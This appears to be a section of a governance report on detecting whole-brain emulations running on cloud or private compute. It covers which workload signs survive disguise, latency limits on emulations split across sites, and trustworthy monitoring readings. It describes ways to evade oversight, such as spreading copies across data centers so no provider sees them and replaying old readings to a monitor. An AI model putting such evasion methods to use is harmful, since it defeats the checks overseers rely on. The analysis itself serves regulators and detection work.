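Nobody has measured which signs of an emulation would survive disguise, so the claims below are inferences from how simulators work and from Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of emulation. A program that emulates a brain at the level of neurons and synapses has to store the connections, keep updating the neurons and deliver their spikes.

Stored connections are the hardest of these needs to eliminate. A program can compress a measured connectome or move it to cheaper storage, but it can't emulate that brain without it.

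The neurons also have to keep changing. *FPGAFly* updates all 166,700 of its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds, or about 1.7 billion updates per simulated second. Emulations don't have to follow a fixed schedule. Feng and colleagues explain in their October paper that "event-driven" simulators update a neuron only when something happens to it, such as the arrival of a spike. This may save less than it seems to. In a brain with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, each neuron receives about 1,160 connections on average. If every neuron fires once a second, each needs about 1,160 updates per simulated second instead of 10,000. Running the emulation slowly spreads the updates over more time but doesn't reduce the number needed for a simulated day.

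An emulation has to send spikes between machines only if it runs on more than one. Golosio and colleagues call this traffic the main bottleneck in large distributed simulations of simple neurons, on both GPUs and ordinary processors. Its timing is flexible, as Feng and colleagues showed by letting processes compute ahead and correct their mistakes. This method repeated some calculations and needed extra memory to store each neuron's recent history, and the spikes still had to reach the right neurons.

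By this reasoning, three signs should be hard to remove: a large store of data that the program keeps reading, work that continues as long as the simulated brain is active, and traffic between machines when the model fills more than one. Scattered memory reads are also mostly inherent to the simulation, since different neurons fire at each step, although some hardware hides them from the usual counters. Program names, message sizes, cache-miss rates and loop frequency are incidental, and ordinary software updates already change several of them.

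A sign that is hard to remove may not be distinctive. The backward pass helps a monitor distinguish training from running a finished model, which is the main thing training could pass for. None of an emulation's needs separates it so clearly from permitted work. Databases also hold petabytes, and weather models also update their state and exchange data for days at a time. An emulation's needs are probably more useful for checking a customer's declaration. If a customer claims to be encoding video but the job constantly reads the same petabyte of data, the operator has a good reason to ask why.

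The slowdown from disguise may also be less of a deterrent for emulation than for AI training. An AI company that needs twice as much computing to train a model has to pay for it and may fall behind its competitors. Someone who wants to extract a person's secrets from a stolen copy may not mind if it runs at a third of its normal speed. The delay would matter more if the emulation had to earn money or talk to people. Slowing down a human-scale emulation would also be expensive, because it would occupy the same thousands of GPUs for longer.

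### Distance slows one emulation but not separate copies

Spreading an emulation over several sites would make each part smaller, but the laws of physics limit how fast the whole could run. Suppose a spike takes 1.5 milliseconds to travel between two neurons in the brain, and the emulation runs those neurons at different sites. The second site can't be sure of its neuron's state until it knows what the first neuron did 1.5 simulated milliseconds earlier. If the message takes 5 milliseconds to arrive, each 1.5 milliseconds of simulated time takes at least 5 milliseconds on the clock, however fast the processors are. In general:

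real-time factor ≥ one-way network delay ÷ shortest spike delay between sites

The limits below follow from the speed of light in optical fiber, about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The supercomputer row uses the 1.07-microsecond delay that Feng and colleagues report for one network hop on LineShine.

| Separation | One-way delay | Lowest real-time factor if the shortest spike delay is 0.1 ms | If it is 1.5 ms |
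|---|---|---|---|
| One hop inside LineShine | 0.001 ms | 0.01 | 0.0007 |
| 100 km | 0.5 ms | 5 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 km | 5 ms | 50 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 km | 50 ms | 500 | 33 |

At 500 times slower than real time, one simulated day takes more than 16 months. Real networks would be even slower, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay.

The limit is looser for distant parts of the brain. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* gives delays of a fraction of a millisecond between neighboring neurons but several milliseconds between regions. A program might also sometimes get around the limit by computing ahead, but it would have to redo some work whenever a spike that mattered arrived late. Nobody appears to have tried this over long distances.

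A divided emulation would also need a lot of network capacity. *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations* (2022) puts the total data exchanged between neurons at more than a terabit per second for models with about 10 billion neurons. Only part of that would cross between sites, and a slower run would send less each second, but network operators at both ends could still see heavy traffic for as long as the run lasted.

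Separate copies avoid this problem because neurons in one copy never exchange spikes with neurons in another. Ten copies of one person could run at full speed in ten data centers around the world, with no traffic between them. Each copy would need its own full memory, so a human copy would still be a very large job for its host. But no single company would see how many copies there were. Companies would have to compare records to count them, and for copies of a fly or a mouse, those records might show nothing unusual.

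### Who controls the readings

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two kinds of people who might hide a job. A cloud customer usually controls the software inside a rented virtual machine, while the provider controls the hypervisor and the hardware. So the customer can change what the job does but can't falsify the provider's readings. Those readings still include memory size even if the virtual machine is encrypted.

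An owner who runs their own data center controls all the software and can tamper with the monitoring. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that such an owner could invent readings, or replay old ones from a permitted job while a hidden job runs. Improving the classifier would not solve this, because its input data would be false.

Rahman and Tajdari list three conditions for trusting an owner's readings. The monitor has to read them from a source that the owner's software can't alter. The hardware has to sign them with a built-in key, in a way that prevents anyone from reusing old readings. The machine also has to prove that it is running the approved monitoring program rather than a modified version that approves everything. According to Kimpson and colleagues' study of covert computing, the protected sources and verified monitoring software needed for this do not yet exist.

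A sensor outside the machine avoids much of this, but somebody has to install it and protect it from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp think a probe on a GPU would probably require inspectors to monitor the site continuously. An external meter could also help inspectors catch crude forgeries in the machine's own reports, because invented readings would have to agree with the meter. Rahman and Tajdari made a similar comparison between one desktop GPU's power readings and those from a smart plug at the wall during 49 workloads.

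Size is the best sign of a human emulation, but no external meter measures how much memory a job is using, so an owner could report a lower figure. An inspector could still count the machines and check how much memory and storage they contain. A building with too little of both couldn't hold a human emulation, whatever its owner's software reported. This check can only rule emulations out, because a building with enough capacity might be using all of it for AI.

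### Small emulations on private machines

None of this helps with an emulation small enough to run at home. *FPGAFly* simulated a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with 25.6 million connections, on a single low-cost board. In 2,000 tests, it took an average of 87 milliseconds to simulate 100 milliseconds of activity, slightly faster than real time. The board needs no cloud account, and its electricity use would presumably be hard to distinguish from the household's normal consumption. The software simulates a fixed network of simple neurons and may be far from a faithful emulation, but it shows that an insect-sized one might need very little equipment.

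Proposals for monitoring AI wouldn't cover such a machine either. Rahman and Tajdari note that these proposals generally exclude consumer hardware, which makes sense if the aim is to find enormous training runs. Covering every computer that could emulate a fly brain would mean monitoring nearly every computer in the world. That would be a huge intrusion, and the detectors described so far would produce mostly false alarms.

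A privately owned mouse emulation would be larger but still hard to find. By the earlier estimates, its synapses might fit on one large server or need a few dozen. A university or a small company could own that many servers without attracting attention. A human emulation would need an entire data center, which is at least visible from outside.

If a brain has not been scanned yet, it may be easier to monitor the scanning than the computing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging one mouse brain at high resolution would take twenty of today's fastest electron microscopes about four years. Only a handful of facilities in the world have several microscopes suited to work on this scale. Imaging a human brain at half that resolution would still produce 300 times as much data. As long as scanning remains this difficult, a regulator could require those facilities to show that the person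 being scanned had consented and to keep the data secure.

This would stop working once a brain's data had leaked, because anyone with a copy and enough hardware could run it. It is already too late for fruit flies, whose wiring diagrams are public. Publishers of fly models could leave out the pain circuits, in line with Sandberg's suggestion for emulated mice, but a user could put them back. If someone did that on a private machine, others would probably find out only if a person who knew about it spoke up.
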